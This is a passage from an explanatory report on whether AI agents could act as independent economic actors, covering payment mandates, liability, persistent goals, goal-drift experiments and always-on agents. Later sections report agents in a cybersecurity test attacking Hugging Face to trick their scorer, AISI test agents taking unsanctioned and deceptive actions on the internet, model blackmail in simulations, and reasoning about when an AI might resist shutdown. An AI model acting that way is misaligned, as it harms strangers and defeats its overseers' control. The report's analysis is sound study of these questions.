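3. The agent finds a seller, which sends a signed offer with the exact items and price.
4. If the offer meets the conditions, the agent can accept it. A seller that isn't sure what she wants can insist that she confirms it herself.
5. A payment mandate informs the card network and the bank that an AI took part and whether the user was present.

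If she is present, she approves the final basket instead. Either way, the signed records help settle a later dispute. A $340 printer clearly breaks her $300 limit. A dispute over a $290 printer that doesn't fit her desk is harder to settle, because she may have described what she wanted only in ordinary language, or not mentioned the desk at all.

An intent mandate is evidence of a limit, but it restrains the agent only if somebody checks the purchase against it. A cautious sponsor would also give the agent a prepaid card with, say, $300 on it, which is a cruder control but a firmer one because the bank declines anything larger.

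The signature must also come from someone with a payment account. A mandate therefore makes it safer for an AI to spend a sponsor's money, but it doesn't give the AI money of its own or the power to contract for itself.

### The ClawBank–Shodai contract

On 18 June 2026, ClawBank, which built Manfred, and Shodai, which supplied the contract software, announced an agreement between two incorporated AI agents. Unchained's *ClawBank and Shodai Say Two AI Agents Have Signed the First Ricardian* attributes the claim to the companies. A Ricardian contract, which Ian Grigg introduced in 1996, links ordinary legal prose to data a computer can process.

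According to *ClawBank and Shodai Ship the First Ricardian Contract Signed Between Agents*, the agents used plain language to negotiate an agreement for one logo and signed it through a standard electronic signature service. They linked the agreement to a smart contract, a program that would automatically carry out the agreed actions when the seller reached the only milestone.

Existing law already allowed for most of this. Section 14 covers negotiation between programs, and UNCITRAL's Model Law would prevent courts from rejecting a contract solely because its terms are in code. The agents signed for their companies, so they bound someone else, as the bookshop's computer does, and any debt belonged to a company. The agents didn't initiate the deal either, because ClawBank's founder had set the objective.

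The companies that reported the deal also sell the technology, and a one-milestone job for a logo left little to dispute. A dispute would be a better test; the buyer might, for example, reject the logo as ugly. A smart contract can confirm that a file has arrived, but someone would have to judge whether the logo was good enough. If an AI drew the logo without human creative input, the seller would have had no US copyright in it to transfer.

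### A missed deadline

Suppose the translation AI agrees to deliver a German manual for a coffee machine by 1 March for $2,000. The customer pays $1,000 in advance and warns the AI that a retailer will charge the customer $5,000 if the machines arrive without manuals. The AI misses the deadline. The customer cancels, pays another translator $3,200 for a rush job, and still has to pay the retailer the $5,000.

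Courts generally try to put the customer in the position it would have been in if the seller had performed. It is owed

$1,000 + ($3,200 − $2,000) + $5,000 = $7,200,

which is the deposit, the extra cost of the second translator and the retailer's charge. The charge counts because the customer gave a warning before the deal. A sponsor might object that she never saw the message. But under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a message can arrive even if no individual is aware of it, and a court would probably treat a warning to her AI as a warning to her.

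If she runs the business in her own name, the customer can sue her for the full $7,200 and collect from her savings. She can't recover any of it from the AI. She might try to recover some from the AI's developer or the hosting firm if either caused the delay, but their standard terms usually limit such claims. UNCITRAL's Model Law leaves those claims to other law.

If a company runs the business through the AI, the customer sues the company. If the company has $3,000 and no other creditors, the customer gets $3,000 and normally loses the other $4,200, because the owners have limited liability. Under Delaware's draft, the company's member might have to add enough capital to cover the rest.

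If nobody can connect the AI to a person or company, the customer has no one to sue. The customer gets the deposit back only if the AI refunds it or if a third party or smart contract holds it in escrow until delivery. Even with escrow, the customer loses $6,200. The AI could put up that amount as a guarantee, but this would lock up more than three times the price of the job, and ten similar jobs at once would lock up $62,000.

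| Who stands behind the AI | Whom the customer can sue | How much of the $7,200 it can recover | Who can sue if the customer won't pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sponsor | The sponsor | All of it, if she has the money | The sponsor |
| A company with $3,000 | The company | $3,000, or more if an owner has to add capital | The company |
| Nobody | Nobody | $1,000 from escrow, or whatever the AI refunds | Nobody |

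Likewise, if the AI delivers on time and the customer refuses to pay the remaining $1,000, a sponsor or a company could sue for the money, but an AI with neither could not. It would therefore want full payment in advance, while a customer who couldn't sue it would want to pay only after delivery. Escrow would let them trade if they could agree on who decides whether the translation is good enough.

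## Persistent objectives

The translation AI's job ends when the customer pays for the German manual. Whether it then looks for another order depends on whether it has a persistent objective, a goal that extends beyond that job. One example is "Build a translation business that pays its own way." This goal affects which languages the AI offers, whether it accepts badly paid work in a slow month, and what it does with the profit.

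### What a persistent objective is not

An AI can work on a long task without having a persistent objective. Translating a manufacturer's whole archive might take it weeks, but every choice serves an end that somebody fixed at the start, and the AI has nothing left to decide once the translation is finished.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the working time of a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. Arbel and colleagues cite METR's finding that this length has doubled about every seven months, and perhaps every four months in more recent data. But the testers supply the goal of every task, and the run ends when the agent succeeds or fails. A longer time horizon therefore means greater competence at a given goal. A model that could work for a month without help might still have no goal once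 the task ended.

An AI can have stored memory and a stable personality without having a persistent objective. It could read a list of past customers at the start of every session and still wait for an instruction. A stable personality affects how it works, for example by making it polite and cautious in every conversation, but doesn't give it anything to work towards across them.

Trained tendencies can be hard to tell apart from persistent objectives. Training may incline a model to please its users, and this can influence millions of conversations. But pleasing one user doesn't advance a project that the model continues with the next. A better sign of a persistent objective is an AI giving something up now to gain in a later session, such as by translating one manual for a manufacturer at a loss to win its regular business.

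### What plans do for an agent

The philosopher Michael Bratman explained why humans need this link between present and future choices in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). People have limited time to think, and what they should do today often depends on what they will do next month. By planning, they settle some questions in advance and can base later decisions on the answers.

Suppose the translation AI plans in January to specialise in kitchen appliances by the summer. The plan is incomplete, so the AI still has to work out which manufacturers to approach. The plan also rules out some options, since money spent on an appliance glossary can't also pay for a legal dictionary. A freelance proofreader who knows about the plan can keep June free.

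Plans are useful only if they are fairly stable. If the AI reconsidered its speciality every morning, it might buy the glossary one day and return it the next. But Bratman thought that a rational person should sometimes reconsider a plan. If the largest appliance maker went bankrupt, for example, the AI should reconsider its speciality. An AI with a good persistent objective therefore keeps to it under minor pressure but responds to important news. Anyone who tests an AI's persistence must first decide which events count as minor pressure and which as important news.

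### Where an objective can reside

A human's intentions are in one head. An AI's objective can be in several places, and different people control them.

| Where the objective is | Who can normally change it | After a model upgrade | In a copy of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer, or anyone else who holds the weights and can retrain them | May disappear or change, because the new model has different weights | Present |
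| Standing instructions | The sponsor | Remain, though the new model may interpret them differently | Present if someone copies them too |
| Saved notes | The AI, and anyone else with access to the files | Remain if the new model receives the files | Present if someone copies them, but the two sets then diverge |
| A company's charter | The company's owners, within limits set by law | Unaffected | Still a single charter, whichever copies work for the company |

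The AI can usually edit only its notes, which are the least secure of the four. Luna, the shop manager, wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. A sponsor can make a goal more durable by putting it in the standing instructions, which the AI receives in every session. When Andon Labs changed the model behind its café, the café kept its purpose because the company gave the new model the same job.

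Copying also raises the question of whether it matters who achieves the goal. Arbel and colleagues give the example of a person who wants to climb Kilimanjaro and isn't satisfied when a friend climbs it. Philosophers call such goals indexical. A copy is an ally to an AI whose goal is that customers get good translations, but a competitor to one whose goal is to provide those translations itself, even though the copy and the original have identical weights and instructions.

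### Goal drift in a simulated fund

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its original goal over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it by putting language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The agent had standing instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. Stocks that served one goal worked against the other, so the agent had to choose between them.

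A run lasted 30 steps, each representing a quarter of a year. The agent read about the success of rival funds, received emails from dissatisfied stakeholders and had to answer distracting technical questions. Nobody told it to change its goal, but once it had begun to drift from it, it also saw news stories that praised its new strategy.

The researchers compared each run with an undisturbed one. If an agent normally invested 80% of its budget in line with its goal but only 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.2 out of a maximum of 1.

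The tests covered four models from 2024, with 20 random variations of each set-up. When the instructions only told the agent to maximise profit, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, so even the model that drifted least kept about half its budget out of the stocks that served its goal. Scores for the emissions goal were lower, from 0.25 to 0.37. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" significantly reduced drift in every case. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, though every model drifted to some extent.

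In another version, the agents first had to pursue a temporary goal, such as making enough profit to pay for later emissions cuts. The longer this phase lasted, the more they drifted from the main goal once they were supposed to return to it. Arike and colleagues see this as an early sign of intrinsification, in which an AI adopts a means as a permanent end. The obvious risk for an AI that runs a business is that it comes to pursue profit for its own sake instead of to serve its founder's purpose.

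### Inheriting another agent's goal

Newer models did much better in the same simulation. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran each set-up ten times. All the newer models they tested kept to the profit goal for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. GPT-4o mini, the one older model, drifted again.

The researchers then had the newer models take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had managed badly for 30 steps. Each model was shown the earlier record and ran the fund for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been steady on their own, generally continued the drift. Models that reason at length before acting resisted it better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently followed the original goal.

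A harder version set a temporary goal for 32 steps before the handover. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to a drift score of zero within ten steps. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the unsuitable stocks they had inherited.

Menon and colleagues had an agent maximise profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its standing instructions to make the goal minimising emissions, without sending a message to point out the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profit. The version of Claude that reasons at length switched, as did the GPT and Gemini models. This is probably the most worrying result for sponsors. Being able to edit the instructions doesn't always give them control of the objective, since the record of past work may have more influence.

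These results also make it risky to infer a persistent objective from consistent behaviour. A model that continues whatever pattern it finds in the record will seem committed to the goal if the record is good, but it may continue somebody else's mistakes if the record is bad. This matters to any business that upgrades its AI manager and gives the new model the old one's files.

The experiments have limits. The thirty simulated quarters cover seven and a half years, but the agent has far less to read and write than a real manager would in that time. Newer models have replaced those in the 2026 study and may resist inherited drift better. In a second simulation, about prioritising emergency patients, the effect of inheriting a bad record depended heavily on the setting.

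Some of what the researchers counted as drift may also have been reasonable. A human fund manager who received repeated complaints from stakeholders might conclude that her instructions were out of date, and Bratman thought that kind of news could justify reconsidering a plan. In other cases, the instructions were unclear. GPT-5-mini struggled to follow the goal perfectly until the researchers spelled out that its budget included the stocks it already held.

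### Whether property would give AIs coherent goals

Arbel and colleagues expect the A-corp, their proposed AI-run company, to turn groups of AIs into coherent agents. Their prediction depends on three premises: AIs need resources to achieve their goals, an AI that controls resources will share control only with AIs that have the same goals, and competition will eliminate groups that get this wrong.

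The first premise is strongest for compute. Food gives a human only so much mental energy, but an AI with more compute can run more copies of itself and reason for longer. Licences and permissions are resources too, because an AI can't do certain kinds of business without them. But an AI with a sponsor doesn't need to control the resources itself, and a limited goal needs only limited resources. An AI that has to book one flight needs enough money for a ticket and has no reason to save for anything afterwards. The need for resources therefore gives an AI a reason to build a reserve only if its goal already extends into the future.

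To illustrate the second premise, Arbel and colleagues imagine two copies of Claude, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. The Istanbul copy controls the company's money. It could let the Copenhagen copy look up cars to the airport but not pay for anything, then give it more permissions if it proved reliable. It could even employ an AI with quite different goals by letting that AI use a small share of the company's resources for its own purposes.

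This works only if the AI in charge can identify its own goals and those of other AIs. Arbel and colleagues accept that it will sometimes get this wrong and rely on competition to correct the mistakes. Careful selection of partners may also not prevent inherited drift. A manager that reads a subordinate's work could gradually adopt the subordinate's aim, even if their goals differed when the manager granted the permissions.

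The third premise is plausible when two AIs with incompatible goals both have full control of the same company. Each has a reason to spend the money before the other does, so the company soon runs out. But even if no sponsor rescues failing companies, competition doesn't determine which coherent goal survives. Suppose one translation company gives its surplus to charities that need cheap translations, as its founder wished, and another keeps everything it earns. Both have coherent goals, but the second is more likely to survive a bad year. Competition could therefore encourage a shift from the founder's purpose to accumulating money.

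Legal penalties also depend on an AI having goals that extend into the future. Legal Theory Blog's *Kaal on Legal Rights for Intelligent Agents* (2026) summarises the law professor Wulf Kaal's argument that an agent with a reputation has something to lose, so it may behave better. Such an agent might also accept a temporary shutdown rather than resist, provided that enough of what it wants can wait and that being caught resisting would ruin its reputation. The prospect of an indefinite shutdown weakens this incentive and can reverse it. The incentive would also have little effect on an AI whose only goal is to finish today's order, because it would have little use for a reputation afterwards.

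### Whether AIs have goals of their own

All three premises assume that AIs already have goals. Arbel and colleagues partly settle this by definition, since they use "agent" for anything that behaves in ways that promote particular goals, without claiming that AIs are conscious. They base their case that current AIs fit the definition on how developers train the models and how the models then behave.

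Training first teaches a model to predict text. Developers then reward it for good answers, and it generalises from these examples, though not always as they intended. Arbel and colleagues compare it to a puppy that is scolded for urinating in the living room and concludes that the bedroom is allowed. Further training on problems with checkable answers makes the model better at pursuing an objective through setbacks, and seems to make it more inclined to. The sponsor's instructions, the user's request and the surroundings also influence what it does. The resulting goals match nobody's intentions exactly, so Arbel and colleagues describe them as the AI's own. As evidence of unintended goals, they cite a version of ChatGPT that flattered users and encouraged dangerous ideas, and simulations in which models attempted blackmail.

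This shows that AIs can act in ways no human wanted, but it is much weaker evidence that they have lasting goals. A builder who misreads a drawing may put a wall where nobody asked for one, without having a goal of his own. The flattery looks like a trained tendency that appeared afresh in each conversation. The blackmail was more purposeful, but it happened in scenarios researchers had designed to create a conflict, and it doesn't show a model carrying an aim from one deployment to the next. Even in the example of the two flights, each copy of Claude gets its destination from a prompt and has nothing left to pursue after the booking.

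The argument about property could still work if someone else gave the AI its goal. If a founder instructs an AI to build a translation business, that AI has the same reason to be careful about sharing the company's money as one that formed the goal itself. So the argument may explain how a group of AIs would come to pursue one goal consistently, but not where a lasting goal would come from.

### The Hugging Face incident

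An incident in July 2026 is harder to classify. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test in which each agent had to break into a practice target, but some tasks were impossible by mistake. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

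Nobody had assigned the attack, which developed in stages from the task the agents were given. Agents that couldn't complete the task looked for a way to trick the program that would score them. They then attacked Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the scoring program worked. METR examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest period and found that 97 had expressed interest in the scoring program, while 21 had mentioned helping other agents or the group. An AI classified the agents, and the investigators didn't have time to check its classifications carefully.

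In some ways, this resembled a persistent objective, because the aim outlasted some of the agents that began it. The agent that set up the main message board passed its findings to another agent with the same task and a larger budget, which then organised work by hundreds of others. Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the group. One reasoned that this was rational because its own utility was "maybe already near zero".

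But a trained tendency could explain much of this. OpenAI told METR that it had wiped an earlier message board on 6 July. When it restarted the tests the next day, new agents began communicating again within about 24 hours. If the wipe was complete, they can't have learned the aim from the old messages. Similar models with similar tasks probably found the same solution again. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. The main participant was a single internal model that OpenAI called "highly persistent".

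The agents also persisted partly because they were mistaken. Within hours they had worked out a way to produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them, so they spent days trying to get around that check. METR understands that OpenAI hadn't included one, so the agents could have passed by submitting what they had.

The incident is mixed evidence for the idea that AIs will share control only with others that have the same goals. The agents gave passwords and discoveries to strangers without much vetting and seldom asked for anything in return. But they had good reason to expect the strangers to have similar goals, and they had no money of their own to lose.

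METR didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training, and nearly all of its evidence comes from one week, so it is unclear whether any agent would have carried the aim into unrelated work. The group kept its objective after some of its members were gone, but there is no evidence that the objective lasted beyond the test.

### Following a purpose that someone else wrote

An economic actor may not need to choose its own goals. A charity can follow its founder's written purpose for centuries and still be a full legal person. Humans also get many goals from parents and employers. Neither the account test nor the withdrawal test depends on where a goal came from.

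Who can change the goal matters more. If a sponsor can edit the AI's instructions, she can tell it to close the business, which usually has the same effect as cancelling its card. She would have less power if she wrote the goal into a company's charter and gave up her right to amend it. The AI would still be pursuing the goal she chose, but she could no longer change it at will.

A written purpose leaves a lot for the manager to decide. Many company charters allow "any lawful" business, which permits almost anything but gives no direction. Even a specific purpose, such as providing affordable translations, doesn't determine which languages to offer or how much to save for a bad year. An AI manager could take its ultimate goal from the charter, but it would still need to make plans of the kind Bratman described and keep to them across sessions.

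An AI would also need a way to respond if its purpose stopped making sense. The American charity now called the March of Dimes began in 1938 as a campaign against polio. After vaccines brought the disease under control, the charity's leaders turned to birth defects. An AI that followed the original purpose literally might have closed the charity or kept raising money for a problem that had largely gone away. To do what the leaders did, it would have needed either the authority to choose a new purpose or someone to ask.

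An AI still running after its owner dies would have nobody to ask what to do. If its standing instruction is to earn enough to pay for its server, it can follow that instruction for years without any other goal. But if it earns more than the server costs, the instruction doesn't cover what to do with the rest.

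## Self-initiated action

An AI that earns more than its server costs could leave the money unspent. To do anything else with it, such as open a second business, the AI would need self-initiated action, which means choosing what to do without being asked.

### Three degrees of initiative

The translation AI could show more or less initiative:

- Scheduled action: a timer or an event starts the AI on a fixed job. At nine every morning, it reminds customers about overdue invoices.
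- Discretionary action: a timer starts the AI, but the AI chooses what to do. It wakes at nine, looks over the business, and may chase an invoice, lower a price or write to a manufacturer.
- Originated action: the AI decides both that something needs doing and why. Although its instructions don't mention medicine, it concludes that patients need leaflets they can read, and translates those instead of coffee machine manuals.

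Acting on a schedule or a trigger takes no intelligence. A heating timer can switch on a boiler, and a shop's software can email a receipt whenever a payment arrives. Such actions don't count as self-initiated, because somebody else decided in advance what the system would do.

Discretionary action sounds much harder, but anyone who has access to a capable model can get it with a few lines of scheduling code:

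1. Wait thirty minutes.
2. Send the model its saved notes and the sentence "Look over the business and do whatever seems most useful."
3. Carry out the actions the model chooses, and save its new notes.
4. Go back to step 1.

A language model runs only when a program sends it input, so even the best one does nothing between messages unless the program prompts it on a timer. The AI still makes its own choices after each prompt, just as a shopkeeper who gets up when her alarm rings still decides what to do with her day.

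Originated action is harder to get this way, because the sentence in step 2 already gives the AI a reason to act, which is to be useful. Requiring a reason with no outside source would be too strict, since humans get their reasons from hunger, upbringing and other people. A fairer test is whether the person who instructed the AI would recognise the reason as their own. A founder who asked for a profitable translation business wouldn't recognise the reason about patients.

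### Initiative without a goal, and a goal without initiative

A system can have initiative without persistent objectives, or the reverse. A scheduled trading bot checks prices every minute and buys when they cross a threshold its owner set, so it starts without a request but sets no aims. A tutoring assistant might plan every lesson around saved notes that a student wants to pass chemistry in June, yet do nothing all weekend if she doesn't write.

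| | No persistent objective | Persistent objective |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for a prompt | A chatbot answering a single question | The chemistry tutor |
| Starts without a prompt | The trading bot | A translation AI with a timer and its founder's goal |

The four-step loop could give the tutor initiative. The bot would need a different kind of program to have an objective, because running it more often would only make it check prices more often.

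### How always-on agents work

OpenClaw is an AI agent that people can leave running on their own computers. Its "heartbeat" wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some Anthropic logins. The agent wakes in the user's main session, so the model can draw on the conversation so far.

The agent then reads an instruction file called HEARTBEAT.md. OpenClaw Lab's *Heartbeat*, an unofficial guide, includes a sample with instructions to check for urgent messages, look for calendar conflicts in the next two hours and summarise any finished background jobs. If nothing needs attention, the agent returns a short all-clear code and does not disturb the user.

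The program has to save anything the model will need in later runs. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes a newer design in which each recurring check is a separate job with its own schedule, prompt, working notes and run history. For work that must run at an exact time, such as a nine o'clock report, OpenClaw Book's *Cron, Heartbeat & Scheduled Tasks* recommends a "cron" job, which starts a fresh session for each run.

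The instruction file largely determines how much initiative the agent has. The sample checklist leaves the agent little to decide except which messages are urgent. If the user replaced the list with "Do whatever would help the business most today", the agent would choose its own tasks, even with the same program and model.

Hermes, another always-on agent, works similarly. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* explains that when a session is idle and the interval has passed, the program inserts a stored prompt as an ordinary user message, so the model receives a request even though nobody is at the keyboard. Nous Research's *Cron Internals* also lists a tool that lets the model manage scheduled jobs. An agent waiting for a supplier's reply could use it to wake itself in two hours, choosing when to act as well as what to do.

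Whoever owns the model account pays for each run, even if the agent finds nothing to do, so OpenClaw Lab advises users to keep the instruction file short. An agent that runs every 30 minutes will run 1,440 times in a 30-day month. At two cents a run, that would cost $28.80. At twenty cents, perhaps because the agent rereads long notes, it would cost $288, nearly a third of the $900 monthly budget in the earlier example. An AI that pays its own bills could save money by running less often, but its customers would wait longer for an answer. If a sponsor who pays for the account closes it, the timer can keep firing, but no model will respond.

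### What agents do without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) tested what agents do when nobody gives them a task. He ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI three times each, for ten cycles per run. The agent's plans from one cycle became its input for the next. The agents could save notes and send messages to a human operator, who normally wrote only in reply. He instructed them, "You have no external task and can do what you want."

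In seven of the 18 runs, the agent gave itself a project. One agent using OpenAI's o3 read up on ant colonies, invented a search algorithm based on them and wrote a program to test it. It had no way to run the program, so it spent the last cycle reasoning through the code and found four bugs. In another four runs, the agents experimented on themselves. One using Gemini wrongly predicted the first thing it would do in the next cycle. In the remaining seven runs, the agents mostly philosophised about their own nature.

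What the AI chose to do depended heavily on the model. All six runs with GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, while all three with Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophy. If a sponsor left the translation AI idle for a slow month, it might write a new glossary or an essay on what translation is.

However, the agents were told in the same prompt that they were designed for "continuous exploration" and had to choose what to explore, so an agent that did nothing would have been disobeying. Their behavior was discretionary action with an unusually wide choice. The runs used settings that keep a model's output fairly predictable, which may explain some of the consistency. But Grok 4 behaved differently in each of its three runs under similar settings. Szeider thinks training on human writing explains the patterns better than self-awareness does.

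No agent requested more abilities or tried to keep running after its session. That is mildly reassuring, but ten cycles is a short time, and the agents couldn't have opened a shop without internet access or money. The experiment therefore can't show whether any of them would have tried to with the means to do so.

*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes a similar loop in which the agent takes prompts and feedback from a user but sets its own tasks. This simple set-up was enough for the agent to refer to its own source code, keep working files and pursue open-ended projects.

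A demonstration in *GenericAgent* (2026) came closer to everyday use. An overnight session began when the system detected that the user had been away for more than 30 minutes. The agent received no task and picked its own from built-in routines for checking the system and improving itself. Its developers allowed it to inspect files, write reports, make tools and do maintenance that the user could reverse. They prohibited publishing, payments and destructive changes to the system.

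The ban on payments was sensible for an unattended computer, but the agent couldn't have bought even a domain name under it. Luna, the shop manager, had $100,000 to spend, but also an instruction to make a profit. None of these cases shows what an AI would do with both money and a free choice of goal.

### Unrequested means to an assigned end

An agent with an assigned goal can still do things that nobody asked for. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, disclosed that this had happened in its own cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which agents using seven models each had to solve a security challenge. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Some of the actions were attempts to deceive people.

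Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of a single sustained effort by one agent. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. They had also misconfigured some prompts, which led agents to believe they could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. But agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed, so the prompts don't fully explain the behaviour. AISI also can't say to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional test.

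The security expert Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026). A genie in a story grants the wish, but in a way the wisher would never have chosen.

There is a reasonable case for calling such actions self-initiated, because the agents selected them and AISI says it didn't anticipate behaviour of this kind or severity. If a salesman bribes a buyer to meet his monthly target, most people would say he acted on his own initiative, even though his employer set the target.

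The argument against counting these actions as self-initiated is that they depended on the task. AISI concludes that the agents were trying to solve the challenge they had been set, and without it they would have had no apparent reason to contact anyone. A salesman, by contrast, would still want money and a career if his employer dropped his sales target.

Some unrequested means to an assigned end should still count as self-initiated action. If a founder told a human manager to make money and the manager opened a translation business, the manager would get credit for initiative, and an AI could do the same. The distinction depends on how much the goal leaves open. "Solve this challenge" mainly leaves the method open, while "make money" leaves open the trade, the customers and the prices.

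By the three degrees above, the AISI agents' behaviour was discretionary rather than originated, because they chose the actions but the testers gave them the reason to act. The same is true of the agents that attacked Hugging Face while trying to pass a test, and of ClawBank's contracting agents, whose objective came from the firm's founder. The difference matters little to a victim, because an agent with a narrow, harmless task can still harm strangers if it chooses the wrong method.

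### How much of its own development Claude leads

AI companies also use agents to help build new models. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of this research and development work. That figure was for August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work that Anthropic measured.

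The word "leads" comes from a six-point scale in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). At level 3, "collaborates", an AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, "leads", it completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a human supervises, corrects it and approves the result. The 26% is therefore the share of Anthropic's AI research and development work in which Claude can do most of a task on request, and doesn't measure how often Claude starts a job that nobody requested.

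Level 5, "autonomous", could include self-initiated action, but descriptions of the level differ. Epoch AI requires only that the AI do the task from end to end with little or no human involvement, which it could do on assigned work. In Mint's account of Anthropic's version, the AI also identifies the problem and works out what to do about it.

Anthropic made the measurement itself, using internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. Epoch AI calls its own ratings on the scale "quite subjective". The rise since February is large enough that some of it is probably real, but the exact percentage is less certain.

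Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, compares Claude's progress with an employee's career. A new employee might fix a broken export button, a more experienced one might investigate why a network is slow, and a senior one might decide what the team should build next quarter. Claude can handle the first two kinds of work, but Anthropic reports large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to choose.

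In one project, Claude agents investigated whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment, but humans chose the problem and the scoring method. The result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

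Anthropic also looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a research session in an unhelpful direction, and asked models what they would have done next. Its best model in April 2026 beat the human's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model the previous November. This suggests that models are getting better at choosing the next step once someone has given them a question. It doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than researchers in general, because Anthropic picked moments when the human did badly and another copy of Claude judged the answers.

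In November, METR published an outside review based on Anthropic's internal data and staff interviews. It found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Anthropic redacted much of the review, and the finding about speed doesn't confirm the 26%, which is a share of the work.

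A monitor can also block what Anthropic's agents choose to do. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, and the monitor checked each action before it took effect. Mint reports that the monitor blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000.

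## Which element is the binding constraint

Removing one obstacle to an AI's economic independence may achieve little if another remains. For example, a translation AI with a timer and a lasting goal still has no legal name, and an AI that manages a company still needs a goal. Economists who advise poor countries face the same problem, because a government can rarely fix its schools, courts, banks and roads at once.

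### How economists find a binding constraint

*Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) proposed that governments start with whichever obstacle holds back growth most, instead of working through a long list of reforms. It gives each obstacle a shadow price, λ, which is how much better off people would be if the government eased that obstacle slightly. An obstacle with a λ of zero isn't binding. The obstacle that looks worst can have a small λ. High taxes on foreign borrowing, for example, do little harm in a country where few people want to invest.

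Easing one obstacle also affects others. The total gain is therefore λ plus or minus these side effects, each weighted by the λ of the obstacle it touches. Suppose a government cuts its tariff on parts but keeps the tariff on finished goods. Cheaper parts lead the protected factories to expand even further beyond what is good for the country, so the cut could leave people worse off. Hausmann and colleagues accept that such effects are nearly impossible to predict. They recommend tackling the obstacle with the largest λ because side effects are less likely to wipe out a large direct gain.

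Economists look for the binding constraint on investment by working down a decision tree. Investment may be low because it earns little, because investors can't keep what it earns, or because finance is scarce. An AI business could fail for the same three reasons: the AI might manage it too badly to earn enough, a legal owner might take its earnings, or it might run out of capital. But the tree has no branch for lack of motive, which economists can take for granted in humans. An AI may have no goal beyond its current task.

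A later guide, Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner (2008), in *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice*, set out how to do the detective work. Lippolis (2022), in *Diagnostics for Industrialisation*, lists four signs of a binding constraint from it. Unreliable electricity would show them like this:

- Easing the constraint has a large effect. When power cuts become rarer, output rises sharply.
- Its shadow price is high. Factories will pay a lot for one more hour of power.
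- People work to get round it. They buy diesel generators.
- Those who need it least do best. Tailors thrive while steelworks close.

These signs help only in comparison, because nobody can tell whether a lack of skills is the binding constraint without looking at what else a country lacks, as Santos and Hani stress in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*. Ghana expanded its schooling more than Thailand did after 1970, yet Thailand's income per head boomed while Ghana's stagnated. Something other than schooling may have held Ghana back, or the extra years in school may have taught pupils little, so that Ghana still lacked skills despite its improved schooling figures.

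### The tests applied to AI

The tests can cover the five elements and also business competence, meaning good judgement about products, prices, staff and customers.

Nobody has changed one element of an AI business while holding the rest fixed, so the evidence on the effect of easing a constraint comes from rough comparisons. More capital seems to help little, since Luna's shop started with nearly five times as much money as Mona's café and both lost money. Greater competence seems to help more. Newer models and a pricing procedure largely ended the losses at Anthropic's office shop, although a newer model didn't rescue the café. Adding a timer takes a few lines of code and has a large effect. A legal identity of its own would change little for Luna, which already trades under its sponsor's.

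The shadow price of each element depends on who is paying. A sponsor can already sign contracts under her own legal name, so she would pay almost nothing for her AI to be able to do the same. She would pay a good deal for the AI to have better judgement, and already pays staff to catch its mistakes. An AI without a sponsor might pay most of what it has for a legal name that a bank would accept, but this is a guess, because no such AI is known to have tried to buy one.

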